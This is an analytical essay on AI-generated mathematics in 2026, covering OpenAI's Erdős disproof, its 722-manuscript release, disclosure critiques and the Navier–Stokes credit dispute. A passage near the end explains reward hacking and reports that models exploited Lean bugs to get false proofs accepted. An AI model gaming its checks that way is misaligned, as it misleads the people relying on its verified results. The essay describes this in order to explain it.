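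- If the same grid shrinks until one unit equals √65 grid steps, the count rises to about 7.9 million. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49), so most points now have 16 others exactly one unit away.

Larger grids allow better choices than 65, but the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, however small, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

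The internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. The conjecture is false only if, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large arrangements of n points with more than n^(1+δ) pairs. Nobody could establish that by having a computer try arrangements, so the "counterexample" is an infinite family of arrangements together with a proof about them.

In an essay written the day after the announcement, Marcus quoted an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport. According to Newport, professional mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning, then rewrote the key parts as a shorter proof in the usual style. The Decoder reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Marcus did not dispute that it was correct.

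The mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed the model's full output and discussed why it succeeded in a companion article that OpenAI released. Most people who had worked on the problem shared Erdős's belief that the conjecture was true, so they had tried to prove it. The model applied and extended known techniques to look for evidence that it was false. Bloom thought AI often gets its most surprising results by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". He also credited the model's "familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery".

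That familiarity must have come from training data, presumably from papers and textbooks. Training data therefore helps explain the disproof, just as education helps explain what any mathematician achieves. But Bloom was judging from the model's output, which shows what techniques it used but not how it learned to use them so persistently. OpenAI might have taught it persistence with millions of synthetic problems in geometry and number theory or with long tasks of every kind, and Bloom's account is consistent with both.

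### A numerator without a denominator

Marcus called the result impressive but complained that outsiders didn't know how the model worked, how it was trained or how much it cost to run. They also didn't know how many prompts OpenAI had tried without success, so "we have a numerator but not a denominator".

OpenAI's announcement had partly acknowledged this. In the passage eWeek quotes, the company said it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but the passage doesn't give how many problems it contained.

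The number of problems tried matters because a developer that tries many can expect some success even if its system usually fails, just as a system given many attempts at one olympiad problem will probably solve it eventually. If a system solves one problem in 500 on average, its chance of solving at least one in a batch of 500, and so producing a headline, is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63 percent. The solved problems can also vary a lot in fame. A commenter under Marcus's essay, who identified as a mathematician, thought the disproof was about as difficult as AI's earlier solutions to less famous Erdős problems.

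A low success rate would make the model hard to rely on, but it would do little to discredit the proof. A valid proof of this kind, unlike a multiple-choice answer, cannot be guessed, even in 500 attempts. The missing number of attempts therefore left people unable to say how reliable the model was, but it gave them no reason to doubt that the model could do research mathematics at least some of the time. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which introduces a set of open problems for testing models, treats the unit distance result similarly. It calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions, and says that several questions remain.

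The new test is designed to show how many problems were attempted, so that a success rate can be calculated. Epoch AI chose the problems and runs each model four times on every one, with a limit of one million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's number of attempts was also clear in February, when it submitted attempts at all ten First Proof problems. The company was less forthcoming about problems it chose itself. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results and described them as a selection. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, passed on a rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them. If the rumor is true, the success rate would be about 2 percent.

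### The release of October 6, 2026

OpenAI began training another internal model on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By September 21, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and this time it said how many problems it had tried, which was about 4,000.

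One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out real parts below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only thin regions next to real parts 0 and 1, and those regions narrow as the imaginary part grows. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that for a human this would be "an instant Fields Medal".

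The success rate is 372 / 4,000, or 9.3 percent, if partial results count as successes. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. They also found that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. The table gives the rate under different definitions of success.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
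|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution or special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is a minimum, because OpenAI intended to add more Lean proofs later.

Whether 5.9 or 9.3 percent is a good rate depends on how OpenAI picked the problems. Leech and colleagues call them major open problems and the rate "insanely impressive". They also count apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. That is 18 percent, about twice the overall rate, which suggests that the model wasn't succeeding only on obscure problems. But an important problem isn't necessarily difficult, and an AI ranking is only a rough guide to importance.

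According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement had implied a success rate of 45 percent. The model probably hadn't become worse. A developer can get almost any rate by changing the mix of easy and hard problems, so the two figures are comparable only if the problems were similar.

Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of thinking per result, or between $1,100 and $11,000. The whole batch would then have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. This is still cheap for hundreds of results, given that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem alone,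 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

### How many of the proofs are correct?

On October 7, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had also counted 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they considered normal for mathematics at this level.

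If each of these 17 proofs was a separate manuscript, they made up 2.4 percent of the release. The real error rate could be higher, since people had had only four days to read the papers, some of which were well over a hundred pages long. Errors can also spread between papers. For example, the model's 62-page solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, a famous problem about solving equations in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release.

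OpenAI had warned readers in a repository note that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

The results with Lean proofs are much safer, because Lean would have rejected a proof with a sign error that mattered. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. For instance, if someone formalizing the unit distance problem forgot to require that the points be distinct, half of them could sit at one spot and half at another spot one unit away, giving n²/4 pairs at distance one. Lean would then accept a very short disproof of the wrong conjecture. Such a mistake is unlikely for the zeta result. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's standard definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

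In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal accepts results that Lean has verified, but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He argues that mathematicians should still study the proofs and convince themselves. That is a good argument about understanding, but Lean is a better authority than most on whether a theorem is true, because anyone can run the check again.

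### How new are they?

Judging the novelty of the results may take much longer. Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected mathematicians to need months to work out whether the proofs contained important new ideas or were "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques".

A theorem can be new even if most of the ideas behind it are not. The zeta paper introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers with particular properties), but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari considered the theorem very strong and thought nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

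This is roughly what one would expect from a model that was trained on almost everything written and can try thousands of combinations. Human mathematicians also do most of their work by combining known techniques, so this does not show that the model merely retrieved the proof. If the techniques were in published papers, the training data need not have contained anything unusual.

### Marcus's five complaints

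Marcus published his criticism of the release on October 7, saying he had written it "in extreme haste" before a long flight. He called OpenAI's report "completely vague" and said it would never pass peer review. The table compares his complaints with what OpenAI had disclosed.

| Complaint | What OpenAI had disclosed | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown procedure | One prompt to one agent for most results; average computing; summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results | Partly |
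| Unknown architecture | That it was an unreleased internal model | No |
| Unknown failure rate | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems | Yes |
| Unknown training and post-training | That training began on August 28 | No |
| Unknown data augmentation | No details in the announcement | No |

Marcus was wrong to write that "we know nothing" about the failure rate. OpenAI had announced the day before that the repository contained statistics on attempted problems, and TechSpot reported the figure of 4,000 on the same day as his post. His complaint about the failure rate had been one of his best in May, and OpenAI had now largely addressed it.

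Marcus was half right about the procedure. He objected to the phrases "same procedure" and "using an unreleased model", and asked whether the system had written each proof in one go. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. An agent works through a task in many steps, so the process was probably iterative, but without the 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used on Navier–Stokes. It is still unclear how many times OpenAI had the model try each problem and what software it could use. The zeta result was an exception to the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it took far more computing.

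OpenAI published summaries of the reasoning behind only ten results, about 3 percent of the total. Leech and colleagues found prompts for the same ten, although OpenAI's announcement mentions only the summaries. They complained that OpenAI had called the summaries "reasoning traces" even though they were heavily compressed.

Marcus's remark about peer review is a fair objection to any claim about AI in general that OpenAI or its admirers base on the manuscripts, but not to the manuscripts themselves. Reviewers for mathematics journals judge the proof and don't consider how many problems the author failed to solve that year. Reviewers of a scientific paper about the model would certainly ask about its training. OpenAI had released the mathematics in considerable detail but published almost nothing about the model.

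### What sort of training could produce these results?

One possibility Marcus raised was "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data". This could mean that the model used Lean while solving the problems, writing proofs until Lean accepted one. The release doesn't fit that description well. About 58 percent of the results came without a complete Lean proof, so Lean could not have been the final test for them. The withdrawn manuscripts also included an error that a full check would have caught.

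Lean could have played a larger part during training. OpenAI might have used it much as DeepMind did to train AlphaProof, and ended up with a model that also writes good proofs in ordinary language. Nothing in the release counts against this. But a model trained this way would have learned to prove theorems, which is the ability the release appears to show, so hidden training data would explain how the model got that ability without giving a reason to doubt it.

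The release does make some narrower explanations unlikely. A talent for finding counterexamples that people hadn't looked for might explain the unit distance disproof, but it can't explain most of the 372 October results, because only 78 of them (21 percent) are counterexamples. The results also cover most areas of mathematics and extend into theoretical computer science, so a developer couldn't have prepared the system for them with templates for a few kinds of problem, as was possible with GSM8K.

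In the odds formula, N is the hypothesis that a system is good only at what its developer prepared it for. The October release greatly lowers P(R | N) if N means preparation for a few types of problem, but much less if N means heavy training on advanced mathematics of every kind. Marcus is right that the results can't distinguish a model with such training from a generally capable one. But this objection is much weaker than the one he and Davis had reason to consider in 2025, when the only successes were on olympiad problems.

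The model may also have practised on some of the 4,000 problems during training. OpenAI says it evaluates its models on open research problems while developing them, and a company that can check answers automatically could easily train its models on those problems too. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so. If it had, the proofs would be just as valid, but the 9.3 percent would be a poor guide to how the model would do on open problems it had never practised on. Given three hours on each of 4,000 new problems, it might solve noticeably fewer.

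### What mathematicians asked for

The best-known requests for disclosure came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board. AGMAI says that they and the company agreed to form an independent group instead, and that its members accept no payment for the work.

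The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the October release, recommends that a company disclose the following for each result:

- the name of the model
- the prompts
- a chain of thought, which may be a summary
- the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing
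- how people came to use AI on that particular problem

When a company releases many results at once, the group also wants to know how the company chose the problems and how many others the model failed to solve. Marcus asks for this denominator too, but the group adds the important condition that the failures be on problems of comparable difficulty.

OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but it followed only part of it. It disclosed how many problems it had attempted and the average computing used, but released summaries of the reasoning for only ten results. AGMAI had asked for a repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI used its own on GitHub and said it was still exploring alternatives.

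The group's list does not include training data. The mathematicians mainly wanted people to be able to check, understand and properly credit the work, and a good citation helps more with that than a description of the training data. They asked companies to search the literature for ideas related to each proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model had rediscovered the ideas independently. This gives the human authors credit without anyone having to establish what was in the model's training data. But a company could follow all of these recommendations without answering Marcus's questions about training and augmentation.

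AGMAI's most basic request was for companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI declined. TechSpot reported that the company defended continued testing because it helps develop tools for mathematics and other sciences faster. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) took the refusal as proof of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". In a statement the day after the release, AHM (2026) called the 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

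OpenAI also promised that future releases would have better citations and explanations, and that it would pay for workshops and conferences on the major results. It said it was working towards releasing the model itself.

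## Did users' unpublished work reach the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof?

Conversations with a chatbot can become training data for later models. This became an issue for mathematicians in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at NYU, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for about a year and had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

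Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he also wrote that he wasn't accusing anyone and didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data.

The pair's work could have reached OpenAI's system in three ways. A person or an AI agent could have looked up the drafts, OpenAI could have trained the model on the conversations, or people at OpenAI could have heard about the work and acted on it. OpenAI denies that anyone looked up the drafts, has only partly answered whether it trained the model on the conversations, and admits that it heard a rumor.

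### What did OpenAI prove?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is an outside force. The problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

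The official Navier–Stokes problem can be solved by proving any of four statements, labeled A to D. Under A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while under C and D, some smooth force makes a flow break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D in which the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite. OpenAI also published a version of the proof checked in Lean.

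Blowup is hard to produce with a smooth force f, though allowing a force can look like a loophole. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts leave f out when they write the problem. If f could be anything, one could write down a flow that blows up and then solve the equation for f. But a force found this way normally blows up too. It stays smooth only if the other terms in the equation cancel almost perfectly even as they grow without limit.

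Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to attack this problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a single solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (ν = 0), but the combined force was not smooth.

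Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth for the Euler equations in three dimensions. They also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, but none for the full problem, so their drafts contained no finished proof of it for OpenAI's model to memorize. At most, the drafts could have supplied the method and several of the steps.

### The dates

The table combines OpenAI's account with Buckmaster's, which mostly agree on the order of events.

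| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| August 22 | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumor that two Millennium problems have fallen and sets the new model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
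| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumors | Buckmaster |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents finish their Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the launch | OpenAI |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and talks to Buckmaster | Both |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, with a statement from Buckmaster | Both |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof | Both |

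OpenAI and Buckmaster give different accounts of the September 6 conversations. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognize the pair's priority. Buckmaster says he got two offers. In one, the pair would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster would write the Navier–Stokes paper without Alpöge and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem.

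Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge excluded for working at Anthropic. He also says that when he said he might go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*).

OpenAI now recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force and claims the Navier–Stokes proof for its own system. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. That seems fair, since both teams relied heavily on those two mathematicians' published work.

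### Did anyone look up the drafts?

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Bubeck repeated this to reporters. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet, which would have included published papers but not private Codex sessions.

OpenAI's account of its conduct is also consistent with the denial. The company says it assigned some agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, others to disprove it, and others to work on different Millennium problems. It says it believed until September 6 that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes. Anyone who had read their drafts would have known that they hadn't, and would have had little reason to use computing power on the opposite answer.

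OpenAI's denial is unconfirmed, but it is specific, and the company's own access logs could disprove it if it were false. The only evidence that users' unpublished work reached the model is the similarity of the methods, which has a simpler explanation.

### Could OpenAI have trained on the conversations?

OpenAI's first answer on training was much less firm. In its September 8 post, the company said that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

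De-identified data is data without names and other details that would identify the user. Removing these protects the user's privacy, but a draft with no name on it still contains the same mathematical argument, and a model could learn from it just as well.

Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts depends on the account and its settings:

- By default, OpenAI doesn't train on the data of enterprise customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.
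- It may train on what people type into personal accounts unless they opt out. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, writes that this applies to Codex as well as ChatGPT.
- Opting out protects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A user who has opted out but rates an answer with a thumbs up or down may also send the whole conversation to be used for training.
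- Codex has separate controls for training on full environments, meaning the files and software a user is working with.

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that it is unclear which sort of account Buckmaster had. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison complained more generally that AI companies do not explain what they do with data when they use it to improve their models.

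What the model could learn from users' drafts would depend on how OpenAI trained it on them. If OpenAI trained the model to predict the drafts' text, the model might memorize parts of them. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained needed around 100 copies of a text to memorize it, far more than a single conversation would provide. But people who work on a proof for months paste in many versions of the same argument, and larger models may need fewer repetitions. OpenAI could also have turned user sessions into reinforcement learning tasks. The model would then be less likely to memorize the wording, but it could still learn that a certain approach works.

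### What does the two-month statement cover?

On September 9, OpenAI gave the New York Times a stronger answer. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the company as saying it was "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" had influenced the system, including through training.

If the statement is true, it rules out the most worrying possibility. Two months before September 9 is early July, so the statement covers the Euler breakthrough of August 15 and everything Buckmaster put into Codex afterwards. The dates alone could not have ruled this out, because OpenAI began training the model six days after the pair had verified their proof and was still training it during the Navier–Stokes effort, when it moved its agents to a newer version.

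OpenAI's post of the previous day gives no basis for the claim, and neither does the passage that Smithsonian Magazine quotes. There are several possible explanations, and they would leave different gaps:

- OpenAI may have a cut-off date for user data, so that nothing from after early July went into this model. Older conversations could still have gone in.
- Buckmaster may have opted out about two months earlier, which would also leave the older conversations available.
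- He may have had a business account that OpenAI never trains on. But then the company could have ruled out all his prompts, with no time limit.
- OpenAI may have searched the training data and found nothing. It would be odd to search only the last two months.

A cut-off or a late opt-out therefore best explains the time limit, though this is a guess. Either would make the two statements consistent, because OpenAI could be certain about the summer's prompts and still be unable to rule out that earlier ones had helped.

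The earlier work was less advanced but still had value. Buckmaster describes most of the year as slow progress through the literature and preliminary results. Before the Euler breakthrough, the pair had obtained blowup with a smooth force for an equation that describes flow through porous material. He doesn't date that result, so it may or may not fall within the two months. The statement also refers only to Buckmaster's prompts, but he had asked about "our sessions", meaning his and Alpöge's.

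### How similar are the proofs?

Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, while OpenAI's agents proved it with no force at all. Zero is a smooth force, so the agents' result is stronger. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said the agents had reached it by totally different means. This is good evidence that the model could do original work on these equations without copying the pair's proof.

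The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to judge. Scientific American reports that it followed a method similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had used. OpenAI maintains that the proofs "differ significantly", and Sam Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Buckmaster disputes this, according to Live Science. Both sides could be right, because proofs can share a general strategy and differ in most of their steps.

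Buckmaster found the shared strategy suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else pursuing it. He wrote that hearing OpenAI had used a force was "a bright red flag", though he had not yet seen the proof. It is also a little surprising that OpenAI's agents ended up with a proof that relied on a force, since OpenAI had given them their own force-free Euler proof as a starting point.

But OpenAI's agents could easily have found the method even though it was unpopular. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published it, the agents could read papers, and the official problem explicitly allows a force. OpenAI had also told some of the agents to work on C and D. According to Popular AI, the company's 166-page proof discusses the two mathematicians' research. A system that had never seen the private drafts could well have arrived at the same strategy, so the similarity is only weak evidence that OpenAI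 trained on them.

Smaller details would be more revealing, as Richard Schwartz's reused labels were in First Proof. An unusual choice or a mistake would be comparable evidence if it appeared in both the pair's drafts and OpenAI's proof but not in the published literature. Both sides have published enough for specialists to start looking for one.

The amount of work OpenAI's agents did is some evidence against simple recall. They exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens. A model that had memorized the main steps should have needed far less, although one that had picked up only a useful hint might still have needed a lot.

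Even if the drafts helped, the result would show considerable ability, because the agents still had to deal with viscosity, which tends to smooth out a flow. But it would be weaker evidence that the system could find such a proof from the published literature alone. Marcus's general argument about hidden training data applies here, but the drafts would affect who deserves credit much more than they would affect the estimate of the model's ability.

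### What did the rumor contribute?

OpenAI has confirmed only one of the three routes, word of mouth. It says it started the project because of a rumor, which it later realized was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Altman wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too".

The rumor was partly wrong, since the pair had not solved a Millennium problem, but it was still useful. People normally give up on a problem after enough failures, but they keep going much longer if they believe someone has just solved it. Without the rumor, OpenAI might not have spent so much on a problem that had gone unsolved for decades.

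A rumor about the method would have helped OpenAI more than a rumor about the answer. If OpenAI had divided its agents equally between proving and disproving smoothness, knowing the right answer would have saved at most half the computing. Knowing that a particular construction with a smooth force worked for the Euler equations could have saved much more. Buckmaster suspects that something like this happened. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because its agents had solved the force-free Euler problem. In describing the rumor, it mentions only that two problems had been solved.

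People also guided the agents with more than a single prompt. OpenAI says its staff used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them to other groups, including the one that found the proof. It says these later prompts drew on the agents' own results. OpenAI also says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts. Reading them would be a good way to check whether anyone had suggested the pair's method to the agents.

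Terence Tao thought the rumor alone was a serious problem. He wrote that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumor can set off a huge AI effort to finish the work before they do. Disclosing training data would not help, because a company can act on a rumor without training on anything.

### Andreas Thom's conversations

Another mathematician has raised a similar question about one of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI said its model had constructed a group that isn't sofic, which settled a central question in group theory. Sofic groups are, roughly, groups that finite permutations can approximate as closely as one likes.

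Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had worked on the same kind of mathematics with ChatGPT in the months before the announcement. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, Thom asked OpenAI whether the conversations had entered the training data and whether the model could access them while it worked. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that he considered the company's answer about training misleading and that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

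Here too, published work could explain the resemblance, because the decisive step built on methods that Thom had published with Gábor Kun. Thom was right to ask about access and training separately, because an honest "no" about access would not answer the question about training.

### Which records would settle it?

Most of the uncertainty about Navier–Stokes is about facts that someone could look up.

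| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did anyone look up the drafts? | Access logs for the pair's accounts, and a list of what the agents could read |
| Did OpenAI's rules allow it to train on them? | The type of account, its training settings over the year, and any answers the pair rated |
| Could the drafts have arrived in time? | The cut-off date for user data in each version of the model that the agents used |
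| Did the training data contain them? | A search for the drafts, for close paraphrases and for tasks made from them |
| What did OpenAI learn from the rumor? | Internal messages and prompts from before September 5 |

Buckmaster and Alpöge could largely answer the second question themselves by publishing their account types and settings. If they had business accounts or had opted out from the start, and had never rated an answer, OpenAI would have had to break its own rules to train on their sessions.

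OpenAI holds nearly all the other records. De-identification makes it harder to find a particular user's data, but if the pair supplied their drafts, OpenAI could search for distinctive formulas and sentences from them. Finding none would be strong evidence that the model hadn't memorized their text. It would be weaker evidence against the use of their work in reinforcement learning, because a task made from a conversation need not repeat its wording. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, and an outside investigator with access to the drafts and the training data could check all of this without publishing either.

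## Does success in mathematics show ability outside mathematics?

Even if no private drafts reached OpenAI's models and every proof was the models' own work, Marcus would still hesitate to call the proofs a step towards AGI, because an ability to prove theorems may not extend to anything else. After the October 2026 release, he wrote that outsiders have "zero idea of how generalizable the result is outside math". In his view, the system might be a step towards AGI or have "no generality whatsoever".

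A system could be excellent at tasks where a program can check the answers and mediocre at everything else. "Generalizable" could mean that a model which is good at mathematics is also good at other things, or that training in mathematics made it better at them. Students who study algebra and French may become good at both, even if learning algebra didn't help their French.

Researchers can train a model on mathematics alone and measure its other abilities before and after to see whether the training improved them. They can find out how broad a model's abilities are by testing it on tasks far from mathematics, preferably ones its developer couldn't have prepared it for.

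### Why mathematics suits this kind of training

Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks and a way to score the attempts. Programs can provide both in formal mathematics, as they did for AlphaProof, but they can do this in few other subjects. If the task is to plan a company's strategy or choose a research direction, someone has to judge each attempt, and it may take years to find out whether the judge was right.

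The quality of the scoring matters as much as its price. Suppose a model succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a hard task, and the grader accepts every good attempt but also a share e of the bad ones. Then

share of rewarded attempts that are good = s / (s + (1 − s) × e)

If 1 percent of attempts are correct (s) and the grader accepts 5 percent of bad attempts (e), the share of rewards that go to correct attempts is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17 percent. Roughly five out of six rewards would go to bad attempts, so the model would mostly learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts, which researchers call reward hacking. Lean brings e close to zero, so a developer can keep training on problems that the model almost always fails.

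The software engineer Jay Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, adds that a famous theorem comes with an exact statement of what counts as success, which mathematicians have examined for decades. In most work, someone would have to write such a statement first. Kruer gives the example of processor design, where a typical project has about three times as many engineers specifying and checking the design as producing it. Even Lean has had bugs that models exploited to get false proofs accepted.

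All this explains why mathematics would improve first, but it doesn't show that a model trained this way learns only mathematics. Kruer believes models generalize well only to tasks very close to the ones they trained on, but offers no experiment, only the observation that software firms still employ engineers who would score far below the models they supervise. Firms might do that for many reasons, including slow adoption. Kruer also suspects the headline results in mathematics depend more on the number of agents than on how well each one reasons. OpenAI's October release is evidence against that, because most of its results came from a single agent.

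### Does training on mathematics help with other tasks?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning on mathematics, science, programming, planning and following instructions. Most models that had become good at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere.

That seems to favor Marcus, but the models differed in many ways besides their mathematics training. So Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same starting model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generalized well to other subjects, while the fine-tuned versions often lost some of their general abilities. Fine-tuning also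 changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

This is good evidence against the idea that practice at mathematics can only produce a mathematics specialist. It also gives Marcus a reason to want details of the training, because he couldn't predict which of these outcomes to expect just from knowing that a company trained its model on mathematics.

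Other researchers found less encouraging results for reinforcement learning. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared open models before and after this training, then trained models on single domains themselves. In both cases, the gains were large on tasks similar to the training data, but they carried over inconsistently to other tasks and could vanish where a task needed a different kind of reasoning. The two papers are compatible if "other subjects" covers some tasks that resemble mathematics and some that don't.

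Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) suggest that whether training in one domain helps a model in another may depend on its pretraining data. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, they assembled about 92,000 training problems in six domains. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on other domains, but for logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables they needed training in the domain itself. The first three domains are more common in pretraining data than the last three, so apparent transfer may partly be the model getting better at using what it had already learned.

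If that's right, one can't predict how far mathematical training will carry over without knowing what was in the pretraining data, which companies seldom describe. But these experiments used models far weaker than those that produced the proofs of 2026, and transfer may well improve with scale. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on leading models, so the effect of mathematics training on their other abilities is largely unmeasured.

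### The developers' case

OpenAI's researchers have said since the 2025 IMO that their mathematical results come from general-purpose models. On social media, Noam Brown, who helped develop o1, the company's first reasoning model, contrasted the IMO system with earlier AI systems for games such as Go and poker, which took years to build and could do little besides play those games. In August 2025, he wrote that the same IMO system had turned out to be OpenAI's best at competitive programming.

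This result rules out a system that can do only olympiad mathematics. But programming is the other major field where answers are easy to check, because a program can score code by running it. The result therefore fits a system that is strong in such fields.

Brown made a broader claim in September 2026, in an interview for Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026). Brown said that the longer these models think, the better they do on "basically any reasoning benchmark", just as a student does better on an exam with five hours than with five minutes. This supports the case for generality, since the same method improves results on many kinds of problem without new training for each. But it has the same limitation, because most reasoning benchmarks have definite answers. Extra time is also most useful to someone who can tell good ideas from bad ones, and a model may be much better at that in mathematics than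 in, say, planning a research program.

The models on sale can already do far more than prove theorems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model behind both products did the following before its release:

- It put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal, checkable form in 30 hours.
- It solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.
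- It designed three working electronic devices from scratch.
- It helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

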